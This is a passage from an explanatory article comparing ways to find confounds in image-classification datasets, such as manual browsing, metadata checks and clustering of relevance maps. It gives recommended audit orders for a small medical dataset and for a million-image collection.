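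| Confounds in 1% of a class | Usually misses them | Finds them if recorded | Usually misses them | Finds them if the maps are very similar | Usually misses them |
| Human time for a million images | Hundreds of hours | Hours to days | Thousands of hours | Depends on the number of clusters inspected | Hours to days |
| Repeatability | Low | High | Low | High with fixed settings and random seeds | High |
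| Expertise | Subject | Subject and history of the data | Subject and some machine learning | Machine learning to run it, subject to judge it | Some programming, subject to judge it |
| Typical false alarms | Features the model ignores | Fields the model ignores | Maps that highlight unused features | Near-duplicates, poses and subtypes | Imbalances the model ignores |

A clustering program gives the same groups twice if nothing changes, but Delzer and Bender found that the groups depended heavily on the layer and other settings. Two analysts who choose different settings may therefore disagree as much as two people browsing the images.

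Crowd workers can judge images cheaply only where the subject is common knowledge. Most people can tell whether a feeder is part of a hummingbird, but few could tell whether a bright line on an X-ray is a tube, a fold of skin or a sign of disease.

No published experiment seems to have given human auditors and a clustered search the same images, planted confounds and hours. Adebayo and colleagues measured people's verdicts on a model, while Delzer and Bender measured how well clusters matched known labels, so their results can't be compared. Comparable figures for false alarms per hour of review are also missing. A fair test would use auditors who don't know what the experimenters planted, include some datasets with nothing planted, and count a success only when someone names the confound correctly.

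### Where to start with a small medical dataset

For a dataset of about 1,000 images from a few hospitals, the manual methods should come first. The metadata check takes an afternoon and exposes the most damaging confound in such data, a difference in disease rates between sources. It also identifies repeated images of the same patient, which must all go in either the training set or the test set.

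Next, a clinician and someone who knows the equipment should look at every image as the network will receive it. At ten seconds each, this takes under three hours. A radiographer may recognise a scanner mark that a doctor has learned to ignore. Fixing the problems they find before training is easier than correcting a trained model.

After training, it makes sense to read the average map of each class, all the maps of misclassified images and a random sample of the rest. Clustering should come last, and if it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that there are no confounds. In small datasets, Delzer and Bender's search missed about half of the exceptions even though they knew the confound. Clustering is still worth running because it takes little extra time once the maps exist and may group images in a way that nobody had considered. Images from a hospital that contributed no training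 data are the best protection against confounds that every method has missed.

### Where to start with a million images

A manual audit proceeds in nearly the reverse order of the automated search, because people can look at only a small fraction of the data. It starts with automatic checks of metadata, duplicates and simple image statistics, which cover the whole dataset and remove clutter from the later steps.

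The next step is to cluster relevance maps for every class and inspect the classes with the highest separability scores. The inspection should also include some randomly chosen classes, because in Anders and colleagues' check of ImageNet the score gave little information about confounds outside the top of the ranking. Labeling features as Neuhaus and colleagues did adds about two working days for 1,000 classes, and it can find confounds whose changing position splits them across several clusters of pixel maps.

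A small amount of manual browsing is still useful. Viewing 20 random thumbnails from each of 1,000 classes takes about 11 hours at two seconds per image. If a mark appears in a fifth of a class's images, this sample has a 99% chance of including at least one example. The auditor should spend the remaining time on the groups flagged by the automatic steps, reading individual maps and running edit tests, starting with the classes where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.
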